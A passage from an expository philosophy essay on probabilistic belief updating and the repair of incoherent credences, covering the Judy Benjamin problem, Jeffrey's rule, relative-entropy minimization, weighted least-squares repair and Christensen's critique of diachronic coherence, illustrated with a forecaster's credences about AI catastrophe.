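Another objection is that minimization leaves out the judgment that makes Jeffrey's rule appropriate, namely that the new evidence does not affect one's conditional credences. Someone who minimizes relative entropy gets the same numbers without making that judgment, a practice Diaconis and Zabell called "mechanical updating". *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) adds that a natural extension of Jeffrey's rule need not minimize relative entropy, and concludes that the rule is not a special case of minimization.

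### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen tested the principle on a type of evidence that neither rule covers directly. In a story based on the film *Private Benjamin*, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. Her side, the Blue Army, holds half the territory, and the Red Army holds the other half. Each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas, so her credence that she is in Blue territory is 1/2.

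She reaches an officer by radio. He doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but before the radio fails he tells her that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters Company area.

Van Fraassen put the question to many audiences, and they overwhelmingly answered that this should not affect her credence that she is in Blue territory, which should stay at 1/2, with 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. But minimizing relative entropy gives about 0.53 for Blue territory, 0.35 for Red Headquarters and 0.12 for Red Second Company. If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, her credence in Blue territory would have risen to about 0.58. As his figure approaches 1, her credence approaches 2/3.

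Minimizing relative entropy lowers Judy's credence that she is in Red territory because the change in her conditional credence is weighted by her new credence in Red. Changing the conditional credence from 1/2 to 3/4 contributes about 0.131 times that new credence. If her credence in Red stays at 1/2, the total is 0.0654. Moving a little credence from Red to Blue adds to the total, but it also reduces the weight on the conditional change, and the total falls to 0.0633.

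The forecaster would have the same problem. Suppose safety researchers convince her that P(C|A) should be 0.30 instead of 0.10, but tell her nothing about how likely anyone is to build such AI. If she minimizes relative entropy, P(A) falls from 0.60 to about 0.56, so learning that the technology would be more dangerous makes her think it is less likely to arrive.

Van Fraassen suggested, not very seriously, that the danger was wishful thinking on Judy's part. But reassuring news has a similar effect. If the researchers had persuaded the forecaster that P(C|A) was only 0.02, P(A) would have fallen to about 0.59. Grove and Halpern note that Judy becomes more confident of being in Blue territory whatever odds the officer gives, unless they are even. They ask whether she should raise her credence before hearing the odds if she knows they won't be even.

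### The main replies

Williams defended the result with an extreme case. Suppose the officer says that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. This appears to rule out only Red Second Company. By conditionalization, her credence in Blue territory should then be 0.50 / 0.75, or 2/3, which is the limit van Fraassen had found. The popular answer would have to stay at 1/2 for every stated probability below 1 and then jump to 2/3. Van Fraassen came to regard this as a decisive objection to the popular answer and later endorsed a family of rules that includes minimizing relative entropy.

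Grove and Halpern defend the popular answer using only conditionalization. They treat the message as a fact about the officer's credences, which Judy can learn for certain, rather than as an instruction to change her own. Before the message, she regards every way he might divide his credence among the four areas as equally likely. She then learns that his credence in Red Headquarters, given Red territory, is about 3/4. Under her assumptions, this is independent of his credence that she is in Blue territory, so she learns nothing about that credence. Because she trusts him, her own credence that she is in Blue territory is the average of the credences he might have, and it stays at 1/2.

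They get the same answer even if the officer's figure is 1. They take that message to mean that his conditional credence is within some tiny distance of 1, which does not quite rule out Red Second Company. This avoids Williams's objection, but the difference between the two readings looks very small for one that moves Judy's credence from 1/2 to 2/3.

Grove and Halpern acknowledge that the calculation also depends on details the story leaves out. Judy has to know what other messages the officer might have sent. She also has no unique way to treat all his possible credences as equally likely, because the result depends on which quantities she uses to describe them. They conclude more broadly that one should find out where a probability came from before updating on it.

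The forecaster's case supports them. If the figure of 0.30 comes from researchers who have studied only the dangers of such AI, she has no reason to change P(A). But suppose 0.40 of her 0.54 credence in harmless AI was for scenarios in which a single international project builds it, and she learns that there will be no such project. Conditionalizing on this also raises P(C|A) to 0.30, but it lowers P(A) to 1/3. Both answers are reasonable, but minimizing relative entropy given only the 0.30 yields a different P(A) from either.

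Douven and Romeijn (2009) also pointed out that different distance-minimizing rules give different credences for Red territory, and that nobody had found a principled way to choose between them. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), they argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle Judy's case after all, and that a particular measure of distance supports their solution.

That measure is relative entropy with the old and new credences exchanged. It multiplies the change in Judy's conditional credence by her old credence in Red territory, which she can't reduce, so shifting credence towards Blue doesn't make the total change smaller. Her credence in Blue territory stays at 1/2, and the forecaster's P(A) stays at 0.60. But the exchanged measure is infinite whenever a credence falls to zero, so it can't be used to compare the options of a person who becomes certain of something.

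Douven and Romeijn also extend their measures to allow for how firmly each proposition is entrenched. This combines minimal change with entrenchment, though the person still has to supply the degrees of entrenchment herself.

The dispute has continued. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports the minimizers.

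### What the conservativeness axiom protects

Grove and Halpern's method requires a person to have credences about every message she might receive. Dietrich, List and Bradley argue in *Belief revision generalized* (2010, final version published 2016) that this is often unrealistic. In their example, Ann is considering Bob for a job. Her credence that he is competent is 1/2, and it would be 4/5 if she learned that he had work experience. She writes to ask whether he has any. Bob's reply is in poor English, which she had never considered possible, and she lowers her credence in his competence to 1/8. When she reads on and learns that he does have experience, her credence rises only to 4/11, and she turns him down. Ann used Jeffrey's rule for the first change and conditionalization for the second. To treat both as conditionalization, one would have to pretend that she already had credences about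 Bob's written English.

Dietrich and colleagues derive both rules without measuring distance. They represent an input as the set of all coherent credences that fit what a person has learned. When the forecaster learns only that P(A) should be 0.9, for example, the input is every coherent set of credences with P(A) = 0.9. Their axiom of responsiveness requires her new credences to belong to this set. Their axiom of conservativeness requires her to keep any conditional credence on which the input is "silent". (An ordinary credence counts as conditional on something certain.)

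Dietrich and colleagues show that we would protect too many credences if we called an input silent on every credence that it allows to have any value from 0 to 1. Suppose the forecaster also has credences about T, the claim that inspectors can recognize dangerous AI before anyone releases it. Her credence in T is 0.5 given A and 0.2 given "not A", which makes P(T) 0.38. Setting P(A) to 0.9 allows each of these three credences, taken alone, to have any value from 0 to 1. But if she keeps the two conditional ones, P(T) has to rise to 0.47, so she can't keep all three.

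They therefore use a stricter definition. An input is silent on a conditional credence only if that credence could still have any value once her other credences are fixed in a way that fits the input. For P(C|A), these other credences are P(A) and her credences about details within each of the three outcomes. With P(A) fixed at 0.9, P(C|A) could still be anything from 0 to 1, so the axiom requires her to keep it unchanged. The input is not silent on P(T), because if she were certain of A given T and had a credence of 0.5 in A given "not T", P(T) would have to be 0.8 for P(A) to be 0.9.

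Given this definition, Dietrich and colleagues prove that conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule are the only rules that satisfy both axioms for their respective kinds of input. The forecaster must therefore keep P(C|A) at 0.10 and let P(C) rise to 0.09. Conservativeness does not protect P(C), because P(C) cannot exceed P(A) and so cannot take every value from 0 to 1. Holding P(C) at 0.06 would violate the axiom, because it would change P(C|A) without any reason in the input.

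Conservativeness therefore protects only the conditional credences that the input leaves completely free, and it does not require the total change to be small. This makes it easier to defend than a rule based on distance, since nobody has to explain why one measure is better than another. But the person must still describe correctly what she has learned. If the article about technical progress also bears on how dangerous such AI would be, then "P(A) = 0.9" is the wrong input, and neither axiom will reveal the mistake.

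An earlier version, *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2012), applies the same two axioms to Judy's kind of evidence. The axioms yield Adams revision, under which a person who learns only a new conditional credence keeps her credence in its condition. Judy's credence in Red territory therefore stays at 1/2, and the forecaster's P(A) stays at 0.60 when P(C|A) rises to 0.30. Adams revision does not apply if the new conditional credence rules out an outcome that was possible under the condition. This excludes Williams's extreme case, where conditionalization still produces the jump to 2/3 that he objected to.

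### The order of the evidence

The order in which a person learns two facts makes no difference under conditionalization, but the order of updates can matter under Jeffrey's rule. Suppose one article leads the forecaster to set P(A) at 0.9, and another leads her to set it at 0.7. She ends at 0.7 if she reads them in that order and at 0.9 if she reads them in reverse, because the value she sets after the second article replaces the one she set after the first.

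In 1978, Hartry Field proposed describing each experience by how strongly it pushes a credence instead of by where the credence ends up. One can express this push as a factor that multiplies the odds. A credence of 0.6 in A corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, and a credence of 0.9 to odds of 9 to 1, so the first article multiplies her odds by 6. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 multiplies them by about 0.26. Applying the two factors in either order takes her from 0.6 to 0.7.

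Marc Lange argued in 2000 that the original problem was less serious than it looked. An article that lowers P(A) from 0.9 to 0.7 is evidence against A, while one that raises it from 0.6 to 0.7 is evidence for A. So a forecaster who arrives at the same two final credences in reverse order has not necessarily had the same two experiences in reverse.

David Christensen and Jonathan Weisberg have pointed out a drawback of Field's solution. If each experience always has the same effect on the odds, a person's background beliefs can't influence how much she learns from it. Yet someone who sees a greenish cloth should be less confident that it is green if she knows that the lamp gives off green light. Likewise, the forecaster should be less impressed by an article if she knows that its author regularly exaggerates. Jeffrey's original rule allows for this, but only because it lets her choose any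 new credence that the laws of probability permit.

### Why the rules cannot start from her original numbers

All these rules assume that the person's old credences are coherent. The forecaster's original credences were incoherent, with P(A) = 0.6, P(C|A) = 0.3 and P(C) = 0.06. If she then raised P(A) to 0.9 and applied Jeffrey's rule, her new P(C) would be 0.27 using her stated P(C|A), but 0.09 using the P(C|A) calculated from her old P(A) and P(C). Minimizing relative entropy doesn't settle which result to use, because the formula needs a single old credence for each outcome, and her numbers give two for a catastrophe, 0.18 and 0.06.

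The forecaster also had no new evidence. She could try to use the demand for coherence as the input and look for the smallest change that satisfies it. In the framework of Dietrich and colleagues, that input would be the set of all coherent credences, which is the weakest possible input. It lets anyone whose credences are already in the set keep them, but the forecaster's credences start outside it.

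## Repairing credences that are already incoherent

Some methods start from incoherent credences. A person chooses a measure of the distance between two sets of credences, then moves to the coherent set nearest her own. This requires only her stated credences and the measure, with no new evidence.

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out the need for such a method in 1954. He observed that there are usually many ways to remove an inconsistency, and that his theory of probability didn't say which to choose. He added that people tend to give up opinions they feel unsure of to keep ones they feel sure of, but he knew of no way to make "sure" less vague. Being sure of an opinion in this sense is the same as its being entrenched. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, quote Savage's complaint and try to answer it with an idea from surveying.

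### Stated credences as imperfect readings

Lindley and colleagues suggest treating a person who states probabilities as a slightly inaccurate instrument, like those a surveyor uses. A surveyor's measured distances and angles rarely fit together exactly, so the surveyor adjusts all the readings until they obey the laws of geometry. In the model, the person has coherent "true" credences but distorts them when she puts them into numbers. The task is to estimate the true credences from the stated ones.

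One of their examples has the same form as the forecaster's case. A meteorologist gives a probability of 0.4 for rain on the first day, 0.8 for rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both, but the first two figures imply 0.32 for both days. The forecaster gave 0.6 for A (the arrival of highly capable AI) and 0.3 for C (a catastrophe caused by it) given A. Those figures imply 0.18 for C, but she stated 0.06.

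Suppose that the errors in her three numbers are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally large on average, and that nothing else is known about her true credences. The best estimates are then approximately the coherent numbers that minimize the sum of the squared changes. If x is the repaired P(A) and y the repaired P(C|A), the repaired P(C) must be xy, so she has to minimize

(x − 0.6)² + (y − 0.3)² + (xy − 0.06)².

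At the minimum, x = 0.6 − y(xy − 0.06) and y = 0.3 − x(xy − 0.06), where x is P(A) and y is P(C|A). Solving these equations gives P(A) = 0.579, P(C|A) = 0.251 and P(C) = 0.145. P(A) falls only slightly from 0.6, while P(C) more than doubles from 0.06.

An approximation from Lindley and colleagues shows why. In effect, the forecaster has given two estimates of P(C), 0.06 directly and 0.18 by multiplication. Suppose each stated number has an error variance (average squared error) of v. The variance of the product is then about (0.6² + 0.3²)v, or 0.45v, because multiplying an error by a number below 1 shrinks it. The indirect estimate is therefore more reliable and gets more than twice the weight of the direct one. The weighted average is 0.143, close to the exact answer.

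On this view, incoherence can be useful. A navigator's bearings on the same point differ slightly, but together they locate it better than any one of them. Lindley and colleagues therefore recommend asking about an event in several ways.

The forecaster's repair depends heavily on the assumption that her errors tend to be the same size whatever probability she states, so that she is just as likely to be off by 0.05 when she says 0.06 as when she says 0.6. Lindley and colleagues themselves think people assess probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than those near one half, and they suggest a different scale for small probabilities.

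### How the measure changes the repair

Suppose instead that her errors are equally large in proportion, so that she is as likely to be wrong by a factor of two about P(C) as about P(A). She should then minimize the squared changes in the logarithms of her numbers. Coherence requires that log P(C) = log P(A) + log P(C|A), and her stated numbers miss this by log 0.18 − log 0.06, which is log 3. Least squares divides the gap equally, so each number changes by a factor of the cube root of 3, about 1.442:

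P(A) = 0.6 / 1.442 = 0.416

P(C|A) = 0.3 / 1.442 = 0.208

P(C) = 0.06 × 1.442 = 0.087.

P(C) now stays much closer to the stated 0.06. The indirect estimate has become less reliable than the direct one because it combines two proportional errors, each as large as the direct estimate's single error.

The table adds two more measures. One is the sum of the absolute changes in credence. The other, which Lindley and colleagues often use, uses squared changes in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a credence to the credence in the negation.

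| What the forecaster minimizes | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| Squared changes | 0.579 | 0.251 | 0.145 |
| Squared changes in log-odds | 0.521 | 0.200 | 0.104 |
| Squared changes in logarithms | 0.416 | 0.208 | 0.087 |

Every row shows a minimal change by its own measure, but the chance of catastrophe is twice as high in the first row as in the last.

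Lindley and colleagues thought that the choice of scale might matter little. In their example, someone puts the probability of a major US energy crisis within a decade at 0.70, but that person's other figures imply 0.65. The repaired value is 0.67 on either the probability or the log-odds scale, but any reasonable average of 0.65 and 0.70 would be close to that. The forecaster's two estimates differ by a factor of three, so the choice of scale could affect the result much more.

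The same disagreement appears with only two credences. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines Amira, an epidemiologist with a credence of 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and 0.1 that it will not. Minimizing the squared changes adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing a version of relative entropy extended to incoherent credences multiplies both by the same factor, giving about 0.83 and 0.17.

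Pettigrew shows that a person's way of combining several people's opinions can help determine which measure of distance to use in repairing credences. If she takes the ordinary average of their credences and repairs by squared changes, she gets the same answer whether she repairs each person's credences before averaging or repairs the average. Relative entropy has this property if she uses geometric averages, in which she multiplies credences instead of adding them and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A lone forecaster who has no view about averaging has to choose the measure some other way.

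Researchers now test language models by measuring how far their credences are from the nearest coherent ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a model's probabilities for two statements and for one of them given the other, in a logic where a statement can be true, false or neither. Hardly any of these sets of probabilities were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments. The distance is the root mean square change, which is the square root of the average squared change per number. By this measure, the forecaster's credences are only about 0.058 from coherence under the ordinary laws of probability, but repairing them multiplies her probability of catastrophe by 2.4.

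No measure of misfit has become standard in this literature. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) looks for a joint distribution that best fits a set of possibly incompatible conditional probabilities, and measures the misfit by relative entropy. One of the earlier methods it surveys uses mean squared misfit.

A repair also has to cover all the related credences at once. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) proves that making each component's probabilities coherent separately can leave a system of several language-model components incoherent as a whole. The forecaster has a small version of this problem, because any two of her numbers are coherent together and she would find nothing to repair if she checked them in pairs.

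### Repairing a group's credences

In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed using nearest-coherent repair to combine the opinions of several experts. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes their method as based on a principle of "minimal mutilation". It should produce a single coherent set of credences that changes the experts' stated credences, taken together, as little as possible. Experts often answer only some of the questions, so one can't simply average complete lists of answers. Predd and colleagues (2008) addressed this problem in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*.

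Suppose the forecaster has a colleague who also puts P(C) at 0.06 but has no opinion about A or about C given A. If they minimize the squared changes in logarithms across her three answers and his one, their joint P(C) is 0.075, instead of the 0.087 she reached alone. An answer therefore moves less when more people give it. That is reasonable if her colleague reached 0.06 independently, but not if he copied it from her.

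*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, published in 2011, gives more weight to forecasters who seem more trustworthy. This helps with a group, but it can't help the forecaster repair her own three credences. Her trustworthiness multiplies all three weights by the same factor, which leaves the repair unchanged, so she needs to weight each credence separately.

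### What moving to the nearest coherent credences guarantees

One argument for nearest-coherent repair is that it can make a person's credences more accurate whatever turns out to be true. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) treat incoherence as a matter of degree and show that, for suitable pairs of measures of incoherence and inaccuracy, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy.

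In the earlier example, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. The nearest coherent credences, measured by squared changes, are 0.725 and 0.275. We can measure her inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between her credences and the truth values, which are 1 for the true statement and 0 for the false one.

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Inaccuracy if the claim is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
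|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30, unrepaired | 0.1525 | 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275, both lowered | 0.1513 | 1.0513 |
| 0.70 and 0.30, the first lowered | 0.1800 | 0.9800 |
| 0.75 and 0.25, the second lowered | 0.1250 | 1.1250 |

Lowering both credences equally makes her slightly more accurate in either case. Lowering only one makes her much more accurate in one case but less accurate in the other. The nearest repair therefore suits someone who has no idea which number was wrong, because it avoids the risk of losing accuracy. If she has reason to think the 0.30 was careless, she can reasonably give up the small guaranteed gain and correct only that number. A different scoring rule, the formula used here to grade accuracy, can favour a different repair, just as a different measure of distance can.

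As the table illustrates, the general result covers only some ways of moving towards coherence. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, describes Staffel's related argument that some small step towards coherence will both improve accuracy and reduce the losses a clever bookmaker could impose. Konek thinks the argument needs a small amendment to show why being less incoherent is good.

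*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for models that give conditional probabilities. The guarantee holds for a family of distances that includes squared changes and relative entropy. Moving to the nearest point in a set brings a model closer to the correct probabilities, provided that the set contains them and is convex, meaning that every mixture of two of its members is also a member.

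The forecaster's coherent triples of P(A), P(C|A) and P(C) do not form a convex set. For example, (0.8, 0.2, 0.16) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.16) are both coherent, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.16), is not. So the guarantee can fail for her. Suppose the right credences were (0.05, 0.9, 0.045). Measured by the sum of squared differences, her original credences were closer to these than her repaired ones, (0.579, 0.251, 0.145).

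Taking logarithms turns the constraint into a sum, so the set is convex and the guarantee returns. On the logarithmic scale, her repaired numbers, 0.416, 0.208 and 0.087, are closer than her original numbers to every coherent triple without zeros. They are also equally far from each of the three repairs that change a single number. She is certain to make some progress on this scale, but only because she has compromised between those three repairs.

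The forecaster could also leave her credences incoherent for a while. *Updating incoherent credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) proposes that people with incoherent credences should, at a minimum, avoid any updating plan that increases the sure loss a bookmaker could impose on them. By one distance-based measure, this is equivalent to avoiding plans that make them more incoherent. She could meet this standard without ever repairing her original credences.

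### Weights as degrees of entrenchment

The repairs so far give all three numbers equal protection. To make one of them harder to move, the forecaster can multiply its squared change by a weight. The logarithmic scale makes the effect easy to calculate. Let a, b and c be the changes in the three logarithms:

a = log(0.6 / P(A))

b = log(0.3 / P(C|A))

c = log(P(C) / 0.06).

Coherence requires that a + b + c = log 3. If the weights are u, v and w, she has to minimize

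ua² + vb² + wc².

The total is smallest when ua = vb = wc. If any two of these products differed, she could reduce the total by shifting a little of the change from the number with the larger product to the other. Each number's share of log 3 is therefore inversely proportional to its weight.

If P(C) has a weight of 4 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the shares are in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1. One ninth of the change goes to P(C), which becomes 0.06 × 3^(1/9), or about 0.068. If P(C) has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of 4, the ratio is 1 : 1 : 4. Two thirds of the change then goes to P(C), which becomes 0.06 × 3^(2/3), or about 0.125.

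| Weights on P(A), P(C given A) and P(C) | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.416 | 0.208 | 0.087 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.068 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 4, 1, 4 | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0.072 |

These weights serve as degrees of entrenchment. In each of the last three rows, she holds one credence less firmly than the other two, and it accounts for most of the change. If the two larger weights grew without limit, it would account for all of the change, giving one of her three single repairs.

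But a weight contains more information than an AGM rank. A ranking can place P(C) above P(A), while weights of 4 and 1 mean that P(C) moves a quarter as far as P(A) on the logarithmic scale. When "A" and "if A then C" ranked equally, the forecaster gave up both under AGM revision, whereas credences with equal weights share the change equally.

With this extra freedom, she can justify almost any compromise. Any coherent credences with P(A) below 0.6, P(C|A) below 0.3 and P(C) above 0.06 become the nearest repair if she gives each number a weight of 1 divided by the change in its logarithm. For example, the move to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.1125 that she considered earlier is the smallest change if the weights are about 2.2, 3.4 and 1. A forecaster who chose her repair beforehand could therefore always find weights to support it, just as she could always find an entrenchment ranking to support giving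 up either of two conflicting beliefs.

### Listing the same credence twice

Even without weights, she can favour a number by the way she writes her list. Her credence in C given A is 0.3, so her credence in "not C" given A should be 0.7. Suppose she adds this fourth figure. It expresses the same opinion, but the repair now minimizes

(x − 0.6)² + (y − 0.3)² + ((1 − y) − 0.7)² + (xy − 0.06)².

The two middle terms are equal, so the conditional credence counts twice. The repaired credences change from 0.579, 0.251 and 0.145 to 0.574, 0.272 and 0.156, which means that restating something she had already said has raised her credence in a catastrophe.

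Belief bases had a similar weakness, since storing "A and not C" as one sentence left the forecaster with two possible repairs instead of three. Both methods treat each list entry as a separate unit, so the result depends on how she divides up her opinions.

Adding the 0.7 makes little difference on the logarithmic scale, where P(C) remains about 0.087. Restating all three credences in terms of what will not happen makes a much larger difference. The forecaster then gives 0.4 that nobody builds such AI, 0.7 that it causes no catastrophe if somebody does, and 0.94 that no catastrophe of this kind occurs. Minimizing the squared changes in the logarithms of these numbers gives a P(C) of about 0.155. The result is higher because raising 0.06 to 0.155 is a large proportional change, while the equivalent reduction from 0.94 to 0.845 is a small one.

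Log-odds avoid this problem, because the log-odds of a claim and its negation differ only in sign. Plain squared changes avoid it too, but with either measure she can still list the same opinion twice.

Lindley and colleagues handle double listing better because they allow for correlated errors. If someone's credence in a negation is always 1 minus her credence in the claim, the two errors are perfectly correlated, so the second figure adds no information and should have no effect. But if the forecaster started afresh, thought about how such AI might turn out well, and independently arrived at 0.7, she would have taken a second reading, and it would be reasonable to count it. So whether a restatement should count depends on how she arrived at it, which the list of numbers doesn't record.

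### Earning the weights

The best defence of weights is that a person can base them on how reliable each credence is. In the model of Lindley and colleagues, the right weight is 1 divided by the error variance, so the least reliable credences change the most. Their example compares a coin with a thumbtack. Hardly anyone would move the probability of heads far from one half, but the same person could reach very different probabilities that the thumbtack will land on its head by thinking about it in different ways.

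To obtain weights, they asked a person to give a range for each of his probabilities, and treated the width of each range as a measure of that probability's likely error. His probabilities for five possible causes of his own death added up to only 0.83. Unweighted least squares would have added 0.034 to each, but with the weights, the probabilities with wider ranges increased more.

The forecaster could do the same on the logarithmic scale. Suppose she thinks her figures for P(A) and P(C|A) are each right to within a factor of 1.5, but her figure for P(C) only to within a factor of 2.25. Since 2.25 is 1.5 squared, the likely error in P(C) is twice as large on this scale and its variance is four times as large. The weights on P(A), P(C|A) and P(C) are therefore 4, 4 and 1, and P(C) rises to 0.125.

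This gives Savage's vague notion of being sure a definite meaning, but the ranges are still the forecaster's own report. She may give P(C) a narrow range simply because she is stubborn about it. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the measurement, a good check on a surveyor's instrument, works badly on people because they remember their previous answers. A record of how often similar forecasts came true would be better evidence, where one exists.

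A repaired credence can also be stable without being accurate. The method described so far estimates what a person really thinks, which Lindley and colleagues separate from what an observer should believe after hearing her. In their example, a person gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.3. Repairing these on the log-odds scale gives the claim a probability of 0.65. But an observer who starts at 0.5, and has certain expectations about the probabilities this person gives to true and false claims, should move to 0.77. The observer needs to know how her credences relate to the facts, and can't learn this from her incoherent credences.

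The forecaster may also have no coherent credences behind the ones she states. Pettigrew assumes that a person's credences can themselves be incoherent, not just badly measured. If hers are, the comparison with surveying no longer fits, because a surveyor's readings all measure one real landscape. The forecaster can still ask what evidence supports each number. If she based P(C|A) on a careful study and P(C) on a first impression, she has a good reason to change P(C) more, even if she never had coherent credences.

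Judgments about reliability could also be inconsistent, and repairing them would require further judgments, and so on without end. Lindley and colleagues reply that one has to assume coherence somewhere, and that it is reasonable to expect more of it from someone reflecting carefully, perhaps with pencil and paper. They also admit that the reliability judgments may be hard to obtain in practice.

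The forecaster's estimates of error determine the scale as well as the weights. If she expects equal absolute errors, she minimizes squared changes in the probabilities, and if she expects equal proportional errors, she minimizes squared changes in their logarithms. The least-squares calculation then combines the evidence, and distance from her original numbers matters only as far as those numbers are reliable. If she discovered that 0.06 was a typing error, its weight would fall to zero and P(C) would move to 0.18, however far that was from her stated figure.

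## Whether probabilistic rules merely favour existing opinion

Weighting each credence by its reliability makes it resist change only as far as evidence supports it. Critics suspect that the probabilistic rules often simply favour whatever a person already thinks instead. This suspicion covers three complaints that need different answers.

One complaint is that people's starting credences are arbitrary. Conditionalization derives new credences from old ones, so if the old ones had no basis, the new ones have the same fault. Another complaint is that the rule treats stability as a merit in itself. A third is that when a person repairs incoherent credences, the weights that protect some of them from change may reflect only how attached the person is to them.

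### How far conditionalization can move an opinion

Conditionalization does not make people stubborn. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) gives the example of Condi, a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has just reached one of four towns. Her credences are 60% for Panama City, 20% for Pensacola, 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi. A friend tells her that it did not hit Florida, which rules out Panama City and Pensacola. By conditionalization, her credence in Mobile rises from 15% to 75%, and her credence in Biloxi from 5% to 25%.

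Conditionalization keeps the ratio between the remaining towns' probabilities fixed, so Condi still thinks Mobile three times as likely as Biloxi. She is right to keep that ratio if she based it on the hurricane's track, but if she made it up, it is still baseless.

One of the repairs open to the forecaster left her with a credence of 0.10 in C (a catastrophe caused by AI that outperforms people at nearly all work) given A (the arrival of such AI), and another left her with 0.30. Suppose two forecasters hold these views, and both learn that somebody has built such AI. They then see a test result that both consider ten times as likely if the AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Conditionalization multiplies their odds by ten, so their credences in C rise from 0.10 to 0.53 and from 0.30 to 0.81. A second, independent result of the same strength takes them to 0.92 and 0.98. The gap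 between them first widens from 0.20 to 0.28, then shrinks to 0.06.

So shared evidence can eventually outweigh a difference in starting points. But the two forecasters had to agree on the factor of ten, which is part of their starting credences. A third forecaster who began with a credence of zero in C would stay at zero whatever the test results. Much of the evidence that would bring people to agree on this question may also arrive only after they have had to act.

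The complaint about arbitrary starting points therefore still stands, but it applies to the credences that go into the rule. Pettigrew notes that subjective Bayesianism allows a wide range of initial credences but is very strict about how people update them. He thinks philosophers tolerate this imbalance because the same sorts of argument seem to support both. He finds that the standard versions of four arguments for conditionalization all assume that a person's updating plan fixes exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Without that assumption, one of the four fails, and whether the other three still work depends on a further choice. Since nothing in the Bayesian view obviously justifies the assumption, some of the strictness may be arbitrary too.

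### Christensen's case against loyalty to one's past self

Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, asked whether agreement between a person's beliefs at different times has any value of its own. It seemed to him that both conservatism and conditionalization assume it does, since conservatism favours keeping beliefs and conditionalization requires keeping conditional credences constant. He set aside practical reasons for keeping beliefs, such as the need to escape a burning building without stopping to reconsider them, because such reasons do not make the beliefs more likely to be true.

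He began with the best reason he could find for valuing such agreement, which is that people's beliefs are their main store of past learning. People don't store evidence separately from their beliefs, and they often remember a conclusion long after forgetting why they drew it. Anyone who ignored all her present beliefs when forming new ones would lose most of what she had learned.

If that is the reason, it should not apply to a belief that stores no learning. Christensen imagines that his wife is pregnant and that he comes to believe, on a whim, that the child is a girl. He knows that he has no evidence, and having the belief gives him no reason to keep it. In another example, he believes that pickerel are bigger than mackerel, then finds that a friend who knows just as much about fish believes the reverse. Neither is more confident or better able to defend his view. Christensen thinks he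 has no more reason to keep his own belief than to adopt his friend's, so he should suspend judgment. One could construct similar cases for irrationally acquired conditional credences, so the objection applies to conditionalization too.

A defender can reply that in both examples Christensen has evidence that his belief is defective. He knows that his belief about the child was a whim, and his friend's disagreement is evidence that he is wrong about the fish. Perhaps a person's agreement with her past self counts only when she has no reason to think her present beliefs defective. Christensen accepts that this qualification is natural. It fits the idea that beliefs store learning, and the qualified principle would still apply to nearly everything anyone believes.

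To test the qualified principle, he needed a case in which it is reasonable to change a belief but there is no reason to distrust the belief one has. Such cases are rare, so he imagined one. He is an amateur with many beliefs about fish who meets a professional ichthyologist at a party and does not want to bother her with questions about work. His belief-downloader scans both their brains until it finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree, replaces his belief with hers, and switches itself off. He does not know beforehand which belief will change, so he has no reason to suspect any particular one.

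He should clearly use it on the ichthyologist, but perhaps only because her expertise outweighs the value of agreeing with himself. He therefore varies how much the other person knows. The last column of the table shows what one would expect if agreeing with oneself also had some value.

| What the other person knows about fish | Christensen's verdict | Verdict if agreement with oneself also counted |
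|---|---|---|
| Much more than he does | Use the device | Use the device |
| Slightly more | Use the device | Perhaps refuse |
| The same amount | Indifferent | Refuse |
| Less | Refuse | Refuse |

When the two people are equally well informed, even a small value in agreement should decide the choice. Christensen finds that it makes no difference whether he uses the device. He reaches the same conclusion about a total stranger, as long as he has no reason to think either of them is more reliable than average on the subject.

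The device might leave him with conflicting beliefs. Christensen avoids most of this problem by restricting the device to isolated beliefs, such as a memorized belief that there are 17 species of trout. A harder problem is that he would remember having recently believed something else, which would be evidence against his new belief. If the device erased that memory, he would lose some true beliefs about himself. Christensen admits that he cannot remove this flaw, but he thinks the verdict is still convincing for the beliefs about fish alone. The argument depends on that verdict, so it will be less convincing to a reader who feels some reluctance to use the device.

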